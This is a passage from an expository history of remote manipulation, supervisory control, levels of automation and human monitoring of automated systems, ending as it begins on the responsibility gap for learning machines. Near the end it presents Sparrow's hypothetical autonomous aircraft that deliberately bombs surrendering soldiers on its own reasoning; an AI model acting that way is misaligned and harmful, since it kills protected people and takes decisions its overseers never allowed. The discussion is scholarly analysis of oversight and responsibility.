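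Black also timed the parts of each task separately. With delay, the final positioning, which needs the most precision, took a larger share of the total time. A tighter hole in the plate made a clear difference to the time for this part with delay, but no significant difference without it. Judging depth was part of the difficulty. Subjects often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it, thinking it was in line. Without delay, they had learned to get around this by jiggling the arm about the target until it looked right, but this was impossible when the picture was 3.5 seconds old.

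Move-and-wait preserves accuracy but takes longer, so it works only when the operator has time to pause. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, an experiment on remote surgery, participants had to trace a path at a set pace that prevented them from pausing. Beyond a delay of about 1.5 seconds, their accuracy fell substantially, and some could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed.

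The strategy also assumes that the object stays still during the wait. A sample that slips from a gripper one metre above the lunar surface lands after about 1.1 seconds, before the image of the slip reaches Earth. The operator therefore cannot reasonably be blamed for failing to catch it, and any mistake he made was in his earlier choice of grip.

Operators on Earth faced these problems in the late 1960s when they dug trenches on the Moon with a small scoop on NASA's Surveyor landers, sending one short command at a time. On Surveyor 7, they also used the scoop to push down an instrument that had jammed on its way to the surface. Nobody had programmed a machine for that job, but the operators could still do it with a camera and a slow arm.

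### Closing the loop at the far end

In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan published a method for handling signal delay, which they called supervisory control. The person sends a goal, such as "grip the block", and watches while a computer at the remote site reads the arm's sensors and makes the corrections itself. This creates an inner loop between the computer and the arm, which has hardly any delay, and an outer loop between the person and the computer, where nearly all the delay occurs.

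The operator now waits once per order instead of once per correction. If four orders (approach, grip, carry, release) replace the 20 moves on the Moon, the total wait falls from 52 seconds to 10.4. The computer can also tighten the gripper when a sample starts to slip. Sheridan points out that this helps even without a signal delay, since a nearby operator may also react too slowly to prevent a collision or a dropped object.

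McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, had already tested an early version of supervisory control at MIT. He simulated an arm with some simple automatic decision-making that the operator could choose whether to use. Operators did not seem to do worse when they saw the scene only intermittently, which suggested that a low-capacity link might be enough.

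Machines acquired this kind of autonomy because the link to the operator was poor. The computer was next to the arm and had current information, while the operator knew what the job was for but saw everything late. Nobody at MIT claimed that a computer of the 1960s had better judgement than a person. Operators and robots still work from different information. A recent survey of remotely driven robots by Feng and colleagues describes operators and robots that disagree about whether the ground ahead is passable, because the robot judges from its own sensors and the operator from delayed and incomplete pictures.

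An alternative to autonomy when the link is bad is a "predictor" display, which calculates the machine's current position and draws its outline over the old picture. The operator can then make several moves before stopping to check. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank simulated this for submersibles whose pictures arrive slowly, and reported good control in conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible. The operator still makes every decision. However, the display can predict only what its designers modelled, which would normally include the vehicle's own motion but not a cable that has drifted into its path.

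Fast, cheap links everywhere would have given engineers less reason to hand over decisions to machines, but still some, because a person can steer only one or two machines at once. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) gives both reasons for moving beyond teleoperation: it needs a near-continuous fast link and an operator for each robot. In the team's rehearsal of a lunar prospecting mission, one person supervised five robots, which completed 82.3% of their tasks although one robot failed completely. The team measured the operator's workload at 78.2% and called this low, though that figure doesn't suggest the same person could have managed many more robots. Poor links again became a reason to move beyond teleoperation when armies began jamming the radio signals of drones.

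### An undersea arm that takes orders

By the 1970s there was more work for such machines under the sea than on the Moon. Oil companies needed equipment inspected and repaired at depths where diving was slow, expensive and sometimes fatal. Fixed automation suited a few of these jobs, but most were different each time.

The link to an undersea vehicle could be as bad as the link to the Moon. Radio hardly penetrates sea water, so a vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. A signal takes about 2.7 seconds to reach a vehicle two kilometres down and return, and sound carries far less information than radio.

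At MIT, Brooks built a supervisory system called SUPERMAN. Brooks and Sheridan explain in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* that the operator handles the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine performs the well-defined parts under supervision. To remove a nut from a bolt, for example, the operator guides the gripper to the nut by hand and presses a button to start a stored routine. The arm grips with a set force, turns the nut half a turn and pulls gently outwards. If the resistance exceeds a set threshold, the nut must still be on its thread, so the arm goes back, lets go and repeats the cycle. Otherwise, the nut is free and the arm carries it to a box.

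No one at the surface decides how many turns to make, but the operator sets the threshold at which the routine treats the nut as free. If the threshold is too high, the arm will wrench at the bolt while the nut is still on its last thread. The operator will have made that mistake before the arm moved, perhaps days earlier and for a different bolt. The routine also records the nut's position relative to the gripper but the box's position as a fixed point. If someone has shifted the box, the arm will drop the nut on the seabed, just as a disposal robot replaying a stored path would grip the wrong parcel.

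The operator could interrupt at any time by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button. By then the slave arm had moved by itself and no longer matched the master, so reconnecting them directly would have made the arm jump to the handle's position. SUPERMAN therefore had a separate takeover state, in which it removed the mismatch before the operator could continue.

### Ten levels of automation

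*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten ways to divide a decision between the operator of an undersea machine and its computer, at a time when people tended to talk as if a system was either automated or not. The middle column below follows the shortened wording that Sheridan and two other engineers published in 2000. The right-hand column shows what each level implies will happen if the person does nothing.

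| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
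| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | **Silence becomes consent**, and the action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The action goes ahead |

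The step from level 5 to level 6 moves the person from in the loop to on the loop, where the machine acts unless the person objects. An investigator may therefore find only that nobody objected, which could mean that the person agreed, was looking at another screen or never received the message.

The original version of level 6 gave the person more time to intervene than the shortened one. In 1978 the computer informed the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but by 2000 the person had a "restricted time to veto". The difference is large on a slow link. If the vehicle two kilometres down allows five seconds for a veto, its message takes about 1.3 seconds to travel up and the veto takes as long to travel down. That leaves the operator about 2.3 seconds to read the message, look at the picture and decide.

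The survey chapter *Relation to Other Fields* considers the list perhaps even more influential in research on people and robots than Sheridan's books. As the list spread, it lost most of its context. The original table covered three pages and, according to its title, applied to "a single elemental decisive step". One dive contains hundreds of such steps, and each could have its own level.

### The dispute over levels

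Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, made the best-known case against the scale. They object first that it combines different functions in one ranking. Finding options, choosing one, approving it, starting it and reporting on it are separate jobs, and a designer can automate any of them without the others. At levels 7, 8 and 9, for example, the machine acts in the same way and only the reporting differs. This difference affects whether a supervisor knew enough to be blamed for letting the machine continue, but not how well the machine can act alone.

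They also doubt that a higher number always means more power for the machine. At level 3 the computer decides which options to list, and the person chooses among them. If a submersible's operator sees three valves listed and has no other way to learn of a fourth, the computer has arguably already made the important decision.

Whether a machine counts as fully autonomous also depends on how one defines the task, and almost any machine qualifies if the task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues mention the driverless cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race that the Pentagon's research agency organised in 2007. The cars were fully autonomous on the course but could not have gone out for groceries. Some entrants could follow a road but not cope with traffic, and even these could be called fully autonomous if the task were redefined as following an empty road.

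They mainly object that the scale treats work as something to divide up, so that whatever the computer gains, the person loses. In practice, the person and the computer depend on each other throughout. A person approving an action needs to know the computer's reasons for it and level of confidence, while the computer needs information about the person's preferences and whether anyone is paying attention. Level 6 assumes that somebody is watching closely enough to intervene, but they note that its list of functions does not include a stop command. They recommend that designers start with these dependencies, an approach they call coactive design.

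In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also recommended that the military stop using levels of autonomy. It wanted designers to state which decisions people would make and which computers would make, and how this would change between phases of a mission and between ranks of command. The task force argued that numbered levels direct attention to the computer, even though every military system involves people somewhere.

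Shneiderman (2020) objects to placing human control and computer automation at opposite ends of a single line, because more of one then has to mean less of the other. He proposes two separate axes, so that designers can aim for high levels of both. SUPERMAN is arguably an early example, since the arm undid the nut unaided and the operator could take back control by pulling the stick.

Defenders of the levels reply that critics have mistaken their purpose. They say Sheridan and Verplank were describing the options open to a designer, and did not claim to measure how autonomous a machine is or to recommend a level. Johnson and colleagues accept much of this. They say that the levels described "the space of design options", that a footnote to the original table allowed other variations, and that many of the subtleties disappeared when later authors copied the short version. They also quote Sheridan's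 2000 remark that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

This seems a good defence of the 1978 report but a weaker one of what came afterwards. Sheridan co-wrote the shortened list. The same paper partly met the first objection by applying the scale separately to four stages of a task, from gathering information to acting. Other engineers kept making single scales, including the one for driving automation. In a later journal debate, reported in EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning wrote that the whole approach was "approaching a crisis". Sheridan replied in the same issue that a science of dividing work between people and automation might be unachievable, and that designers of large systems would continue to rely mostly on experience and trial and error.

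The levels are still useful for asking about one decision at a time. A submersible might hold its depth at level 10, propose a grip at level 5 and leave the choice of valve to the operator at level 1. If it then breaks the valve, an investigator can ask who chose that valve and who approved that grip. A single middling level for the whole vehicle would not help answer either question.

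## Automated machines and the people who monitor them, 1961 to 2003

Manufacturers automated factory work because much of it was hot, heavy and repetitive. Engineers gave undersea arms some control of their own because the operator was far away and saw everything after a delay, but a factory worker stood only a few metres from the machine.

### The Unimate and its programmer

In 1961 General Motors began using the first Unimate, an industrial robot invented by George Devol, at a plant near Trenton, New Jersey. The hydraulic arm weighed nearly two tonnes and lifted hot castings out of a die-casting machine.

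A technician first had to teach the robot by using hand controls to move the arm to each position in turn and pressing a button to record that position on a magnetic drum. When the robot ran, a feedback loop brought each joint to the recorded position, and the controller then read the next one. A switch on the die-casting machine could make the arm wait until the die had opened.

No such loop tracked the casting. If a casting stuck in the die, the arm would move to the cooling tank without it, unless someone had fitted a sensor to check for the casting.

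As with the bomb-disposal robot's stored path, the programmer had made nearly all the choices beforehand, and the worker could only start or stop the robot. He could no longer make the small corrections that a person with tongs makes without thinking, such as tugging again at a casting that sticks. The person who could change the robot's movements might not be there when the night shift ran it.

A stop button was useless to someone within reach of a robot's arm. In January 1979 a transfer robot at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. The robot's arm hit him from behind, and no alarm sounded. In 1983 a jury ordered the robot's manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay his family $10 million.

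Kenji Urada died in 1981 while attending to a robot at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan. According to the factory, opening the gate in the safety fence would have cut the power, but Urada climbed over the fence and then brushed against the start switch. One could blame him for bypassing the gate, but also the designers for not expecting somebody to climb the fence to save a few minutes on a small repair.

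### Bainbridge's ironies

In power stations and chemical plants, computers usually ran the process in normal conditions while an operator watched the instruments, ready to take over if something went wrong. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this arrangement gives people the work they are worst at. Her five-page article reports no experiment of its own, but it is still the usual starting point for the subject.

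She begins with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and want to eliminate him. But designers also make errors, and the operator has to deal with them. Designers also leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may have nothing in common except their difficulty.

Two kinds of work remain for the operator, taking over from the computer and monitoring it. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a computer do the job, an experienced operator may perform like a novice. He then can't be sure whether a swinging gauge indicates a fault in the plant or the effect of his own clumsy correction. He also needs more skill than usual, because he has to take over when the plant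 is behaving strangely.

The operator also needs two kinds of knowledge. The first is how the plant works, which people learn by controlling it and forget when they stop. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire. The second is what the plant is doing at the moment. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

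An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to warm up. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots put the aircraft into a stall and never recognised that it had stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was worse, though it sounds easier. Laboratory studies from the 1940s onwards had found that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

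Bainbridge's best argument is that the human monitor has been given "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and uses more measurements, so the operator cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because his judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why his judgement should override the computer's decision.

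Training only partly solves the problem. Instructors cannot simulate faults that nobody has imagined, so they have to teach general strategies. They may also train operators to follow written procedures, though operators are needed for the situations that the procedures do not fit. Operators get less practice as the automation works better, so Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems may need the greatest spending on training.

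As remedies, she proposed that a plant should shut itself down if doing so is cheap, and that the response to a failure that develops within seconds should be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. In other plants, operators could control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing leak can hide it until the leak is too large to control.

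By this argument, a plant operator may not be to blame for a failure even if he had full authority to take over. He may not have known what was happening, or may have lost the skill to intervene, and either would be a reason not to blame him. Responsibility may lie with whoever decided, years earlier, that he would spend his shifts monitoring the machines.

### Four stages instead of one scale

In the 2000 paper that shortened Sheridan and Verplank's list, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages:

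1. acquiring information, as when a radar scans the sky;
2. analysing it, as when software predicts where an aircraft is heading;
3. selecting an action, such as a turn to the left;
4. carrying the action out.

A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. An air traffic computer might do nearly all the information gathering and prediction, suggest one of several possible turns, and leave the controller to speak to the pilot.

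They advised designers to assess a combination on paper, starting with how it would affect people's mental workload, their understanding of what is going on (which psychologists call situation awareness), and their risk of growing complacent or losing skills. Only after this did they consider the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. In general, they were more willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information than to automate decisions in which a mistake could have severe consequences.

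Automating one stage can limit what a person can do in the others. If software that only handles information leaves an aircraft off the controller's screen, the controller cannot give that aircraft instructions because he doesn't know about it.

### Why people miss failures

Bainbridge's claims about monitoring needed testing with automation that sometimes failed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments in which a total of 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

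For some people, the routine's reliability (the percentage of malfunctions it detected) stayed low or stayed high. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it had missed. Parasuraman and his colleagues called this complacency and said they had found the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance.

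When monitoring was their only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable the routine was. This limits Bainbridge's point about the half hour, because people could watch a dull display well, at least in short sessions with failures far more frequent than in a real plant. They missed failures when they had other work to do, and companies usually buy automation so that people can do other work.

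Poor monitoring does not make automation a bad bargain. If the routine catches a share r of malfunctions and the person catches a share d of the rest, the share that both miss is

(1 − r)(1 − d).

Suppose an operator working alone catches 80% of malfunctions and misses 20%. The company then adds an automated routine that catches 90%, and the operator becomes so complacent that he catches only 30% of the rest. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. The company has fewer accidents than before, but in each one that remains, an investigator will find that the operator missed a malfunction he would probably have caught when working alone.

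Researchers disagree about whether an operator who misses a failure is complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, two researchers on human supervision of machines, objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not show that anyone was careless. A person with three tasks ought to look less often at the one that a reliable computer is handling, and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the computer fails. They argued that to prove complacency, experimenters would have to work out how often an ideal monitor would look and show that people look less often. Inquiries should probably apply the same test, but they seldom can because they rarely have records of where the operator was looking.

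One way to keep people alert is "adaptive" automation, which shifts tasks between person and computer as conditions change. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, describe experiments with it and say that it reduces complacency at least partly. Bainbridge had already warned against another method, deliberately adding failures, because operators would stop trusting the computer.

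### Normal running and failure

In 2000 David Kaber, Emrah Onal and Mica Endsley used a simulated telerobot that handled nuclear material to test how automation affects operators' performance, both in normal running and after a failure. People operated the robot at several levels of automation, and the experimenters also made the automation fail so that people had to control the robot themselves. In normal running, more automation generally improved performance and reduced workload. After a failure this advantage tended to reverse, and people who had stayed more involved in controlling the robot coped better.

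Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, including Wickens, combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They defined a higher degree of automation as a higher level or a later stage of the task. As the degree rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after automation failures got worse. These declines were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. For example, a computer that displays an aircraft's predicted path leaves the controller to decide how to respond. If it also proposes the response, the controller has less reason to work one out and has none ready if the computer fails.

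Wickens did not regard the trade-off as inevitable. In Hancock and colleagues' article a year earlier, he mentioned a 2010 analysis in which automation that improved routine performance did not necessarily make people worse at handling failures. He suggested that clear displays and training to expect the unexpected might protect against such a decline. He also cited an experiment with a remotely driven rover, in which sounds and visual cues about changes in the automation helped operators keep track of it.

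A more basic doubt is whether results from simplified laboratory tasks apply to experienced crews. Jamieson and Skraaning, whose criticism of levels of automation Sheridan answered, agreed with Kaber that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. In their reply to him, they wrote that researchers should move on to the problems of real operating environments. When they tested licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator, they did not find the predicted trade-off. Such operators work in teams and have years of training, so they may be better protected than volunteers who have just learned the task.

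The trade-off is well supported as a tendency in experiments, but it cannot be used to predict how a particular crew will perform. An inquiry would learn more from the crew's training records and last simulator test than from the level of automation they were using.

### Feeling in control

Many people who work with automation say that they no longer feel they are doing the job themselves. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, measured this feeling using intentional binding, an illusion in which the interval between a deliberate action and its effect seems shorter than the same interval after an involuntary movement. Psychologists use this illusion to estimate how far people feel responsible for an effect without asking them directly.

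Thirteen staff of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert in controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. When another aircraft appeared on their route, someone or something had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. The computer always detected the conflict, and the experimenters varied the rest:

| Setting | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Presses the button |
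|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay. Each participant did nine trials at each setting, then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

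Both measures indicated that people felt less in control at each step down the table. The result for setting 4 may not be comparable, because people made no keypress there and so were timing something different. In the other three settings they pressed the same button, and the delay still seemed longer when the computer had done more of the work beforehand. Pressing a button to approve the computer's plan apparently feels different from pressing it to carry out your own. This finding is awkward for designers who count a system as under human control because a person has to press "confirm".

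The experiment has weaknesses besides its size. At the shortest delay, the setting had no significant effect on the estimates. Berberian and colleagues suggested that this was because binding works only over a range of delays that suits the task. They also reported that the two measures were closely correlated within each person, but any two measures that rise or fall steadily across only four settings will correlate strongly.

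The machine's reliability, as well as the division of work, affects how much people feel in control, according to *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (2023). Some researchers suspect that losing this feeling is one reason people take over badly from machines, as *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) describes. Berberian and colleagues had left open whether people who feel more in control also perform better.

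It may also matter whose automation it is. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine four household robots and rate their sense of agency with each on a five-point scale. The user drove one of the robots. Another acted autonomously after learning from the user's demonstrations, a third was fully autonomous under the manufacturer's program, and a professional operated the last from a distance. In the statistical model they fitted to the ratings, autonomy alone lowered the score by 0.87 points and a third party's involvement alone lowered it by 2.00. With both present, an interaction term gave back 0.98. Compared with the robot that the user drove, the predicted scores therefore fall by

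- 0.87 for the robot that the user taught,
- 1.88 for the fully autonomous robot,
- 2.00 for the robot that a stranger drove.

People felt about as little control over a robot with a human driver as over one with no driver. They felt much more control over a robot they had taught themselves, although it acted on its own. This suggests that the worker beside a Unimate would have felt more in control if he had recorded its movements himself. The evidence is thin, since all 21 participants were aged 18 to 34, 18 of them were women, and none used the robots they were rating. Yang and colleagues used a questionnaire because of recent doubts about whether time-estimation methods like Berberian's predict anything useful.

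Feelings of control can be mistaken. People may feel detached even though they had every chance to prevent an accident, or feel in charge when they had none.

### Measuring a person's influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to measure a person's influence on an outcome by how well the outcome can be predicted from the machine's part alone. The person's own contribution ranges from none, when the machine's part fully determines the outcome, to complete, when the machine's part does not help predict it.

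They express this with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an outcome X with possible values x,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The person's share of responsibility for the outcome Z is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z),

where Y stands for everything the machine did, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. The share runs from 0 to 1.

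Suppose a computer at an air-defence post recommends "fire" half the time and "hold" half the time, and the operator has the final word. Suppose also that the operator reverses 10% of the recommendations at random. The final decisions still split evenly, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision with 90% confidence, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47.

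The operator scores 0.47. One who reverses 2% scores about 0.14. Carrying on with the same formula gives some odd results:

| Recommendations reversed at random | Operator's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| All | 0 |

An operator who ignores the computer gets full marks, even if she decides by tossing a coin. An operator who always does the opposite of what the computer recommends scores zero, because the recommendation still predicts her decision perfectly. If an expert reversed only the 10% of recommendations that were wrong, evenly divided between "fire" and "hold", she would score 0.47, the same as the operator who reverses 10% at random. The formula measures a person's influence on the outcome, but not whether that influence was wise. The result can fairly be called "responsibility" only in the causal sense, which is how Douer and Meyer use the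 word.

Their own application avoids the coin-tosser by assuming a perfectly rational operator who must tell targets from harmless objects. The operator knows how good the computer is and combines its advice with independent information. If the computer discriminates more than twice as well as the person, on a standard measure, the person's share of responsibility falls below 20%. If it discriminates three times as well, the share is close to zero. When the two are equally good, the share is 40 to 60% if both are accurate and 60 to 80% if both are poor, because poor advice is not worth following. The operator can reject every recommendation but rarely has good reason to.

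Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, because it may make somebody answerable for outcomes they barely influence. A person has a large share in the outcome only if they contribute something the machine lacks, such as a separate source of information or different priorities. In one of their examples, the computer is three times as good as the operator, and the operator's share is under 10%. It rises to 40 or 50% if the operator and the designers have very different thresholds for engaging a target, as they might if the operator thought hitting a civilian was much worse than the designers did.

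Douer and Meyer also find that a person who must approve an attack and one who can only veto it may have the same share of responsibility. This is surprising because the difference matters so much when the person does nothing. The result follows from leaving time out of the model, which means the operator always makes a decision. They list this omission among the model's limits, and *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a later demonstration of the measure, still describes the measure as a first step.

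### Two air-defence disasters

The crews of warships and missile batteries have little time to make decisions. In 1988 an American crew misread correct data from their computers, and in 2003 American crews acted on incorrect computer classifications. Official inquiries examined both disasters.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the Airbus climbing along its normal route. But a crew member reported a military identification code associated with F-14 fighters. According to the navy's inquiry, he had probably left his equipment set to listen at the airport, where it picked up a different aircraft. Others called out that the approaching aircraft was descending and gaining speed. Captain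 Will Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

The recordings from Aegis showed that the aircraft had been climbing throughout. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that the system had worked as designed and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. The crew were expecting an attack and interpreted what they saw to fit that expectation.

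He did not recommend disciplining the captain, who had acted on what his crew told him. He also held that Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly over a battle. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held Iran principally responsible. Both judgments came from within the American military, and Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

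The designers of the displays had some part in the mistake, so "human error" is too simple a description of it. Every figure that Aegis produced for the aircraft's altitude was right, but the large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude. Crew members had to read it as a number on a smaller screen and compare successive readings, in the middle of a gunfight, to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The inquiry recommended examining the design of the displays.

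In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April another Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

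Laid out by the four stages, the errors on the *Vincennes* and in the Tornado case come at the same point, but people made one and software made the other:

| Stage | *Vincennes* | Patriot and the Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar, correct on height and course | Radar saw the aircraft but received no friendly identification |
| Analysing it | **The crew took an airliner for a fighter** | **The software took an aircraft for a missile** |
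| Selecting the action | The captain | The crew, following the classification |
| Carrying it out | The ship's missile system, once authorised | The battery's missile system, once authorised |

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry identified several causes. It found that Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered many such weapons and not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery was working on its own, without the communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the air traffic, and it lacked the codes for one identification mode. The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but had been taught to react quickly and trust the system, not to recognise false alarms.

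The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and faulted identification equipment that worked badly, poor information sharing between air-defence units, and largely automatic operation. The army had designed Patriot's procedures for heavy missile attacks, but the board counted only nine ballistic missile attacks and some 41,000 allied sorties. At those numbers, software that mistook just one sortie in a thousand for a missile would raise about 41 false alarms for nine real attacks, so a crew trained to trust every alarm would usually be wrong.

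The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control. Whether that helps depends on what the operators know. A Patriot crew with no link to other units has little information that the software lacks, so by Douer and Meyer's reasoning, the crew's right to object would change few outcomes. In that situation, the missing communications equipment mattered more than the number of approvals the crew had to give.

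The F/A-18 case also shows how a crew can lose the chance to object without noticing. The defence analyst Paul Scharre writes in his 2018 book *Army of None* that the officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system fired once the launchers were ready because it was in automatic mode.

The crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire themselves. Waiting a little longer would probably have saved the aircraft. The British board concluded that the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But the army had trained the crew to engage early.

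## The argument that autonomous machines leave nobody responsible, from 2004

The British inquiry into the Tornado could identify people who might have prevented the deaths, including those who had taught Patriot crews to trust the system. In 2004, a year after that accident, the programmer turned philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that some machines leave nobody responsible for the harm they cause. His paper's title gave the debate its name, though the philosopher John Danaher has called the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (The Irish Times, 2023).

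### Machines that change their own rules

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with the usual division of responsibility between a tool's maker and its user, which he argues is set by the operating manual. The operator is responsible for the behaviour the manual describes, and the maker for anything else the machine does because of a flaw. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so someone who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

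This arrangement works only if the maker knows what the machine will do. Matthias describes how programmers have gradually lost that knowledge:

| Technique | What the designer decides | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | Every instruction | Nothing; he can find and correct any error |
| Expert system, which reasons from written rules | The rules and facts | Control over the order in which the program uses them |
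| Neural network | The layout of the network and the training examples | The ability to read what it has learned |
| Reinforcement learning | The goal, as a score to maximise | A finished version to test, because it keeps changing in use |
| Genetic programming, in which programs compete and recombine | The test that the programs must pass | Writing the code |

A neural network stores what it has learned as many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's answers match the examples. It contains no written rules, so the designer can only test it on cases and look at the output. In reinforcement learning, the machine tries different actions and repeats the ones that score well, so it has to make mistakes to improve. Suppose the lifts in a tower make 5,000 trips a day and their controller experiments on 2% of them. Passengers then take 100 experimental trips a day, and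 the designer can't remove the bad ones without also stopping the learning.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift of this kind leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible value, but it could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait. The argument runs roughly as follows:

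1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or steer its particular actions.
3. Nobody else has that control.
4. Therefore, for a growing class of machine actions, there is nobody whom it is just to hold responsible.

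Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay cause a technician on Earth to steer a Mars vehicle into a hole, society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines would make such cases common, and he doubts that people will give up the machines, since fixed programs can't handle tasks like traffic control or planetary exploration. Having an expert check each decision would not help either. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. If a pathologist were available to check its work, nobody would need the program.

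The second premise now holds only in part. Manufacturers can avoid much of the problem by training a network and freezing its weights before they sell it, which gives them a fixed version to test. But they still cannot read what the network has learned, and it can respond strangely to inputs the tests did not cover.

### Sparrow's three candidates

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. There is no targeting error. The machine understands the situation and has a reason for attacking, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument can be set out in six steps:

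1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if, typically, nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
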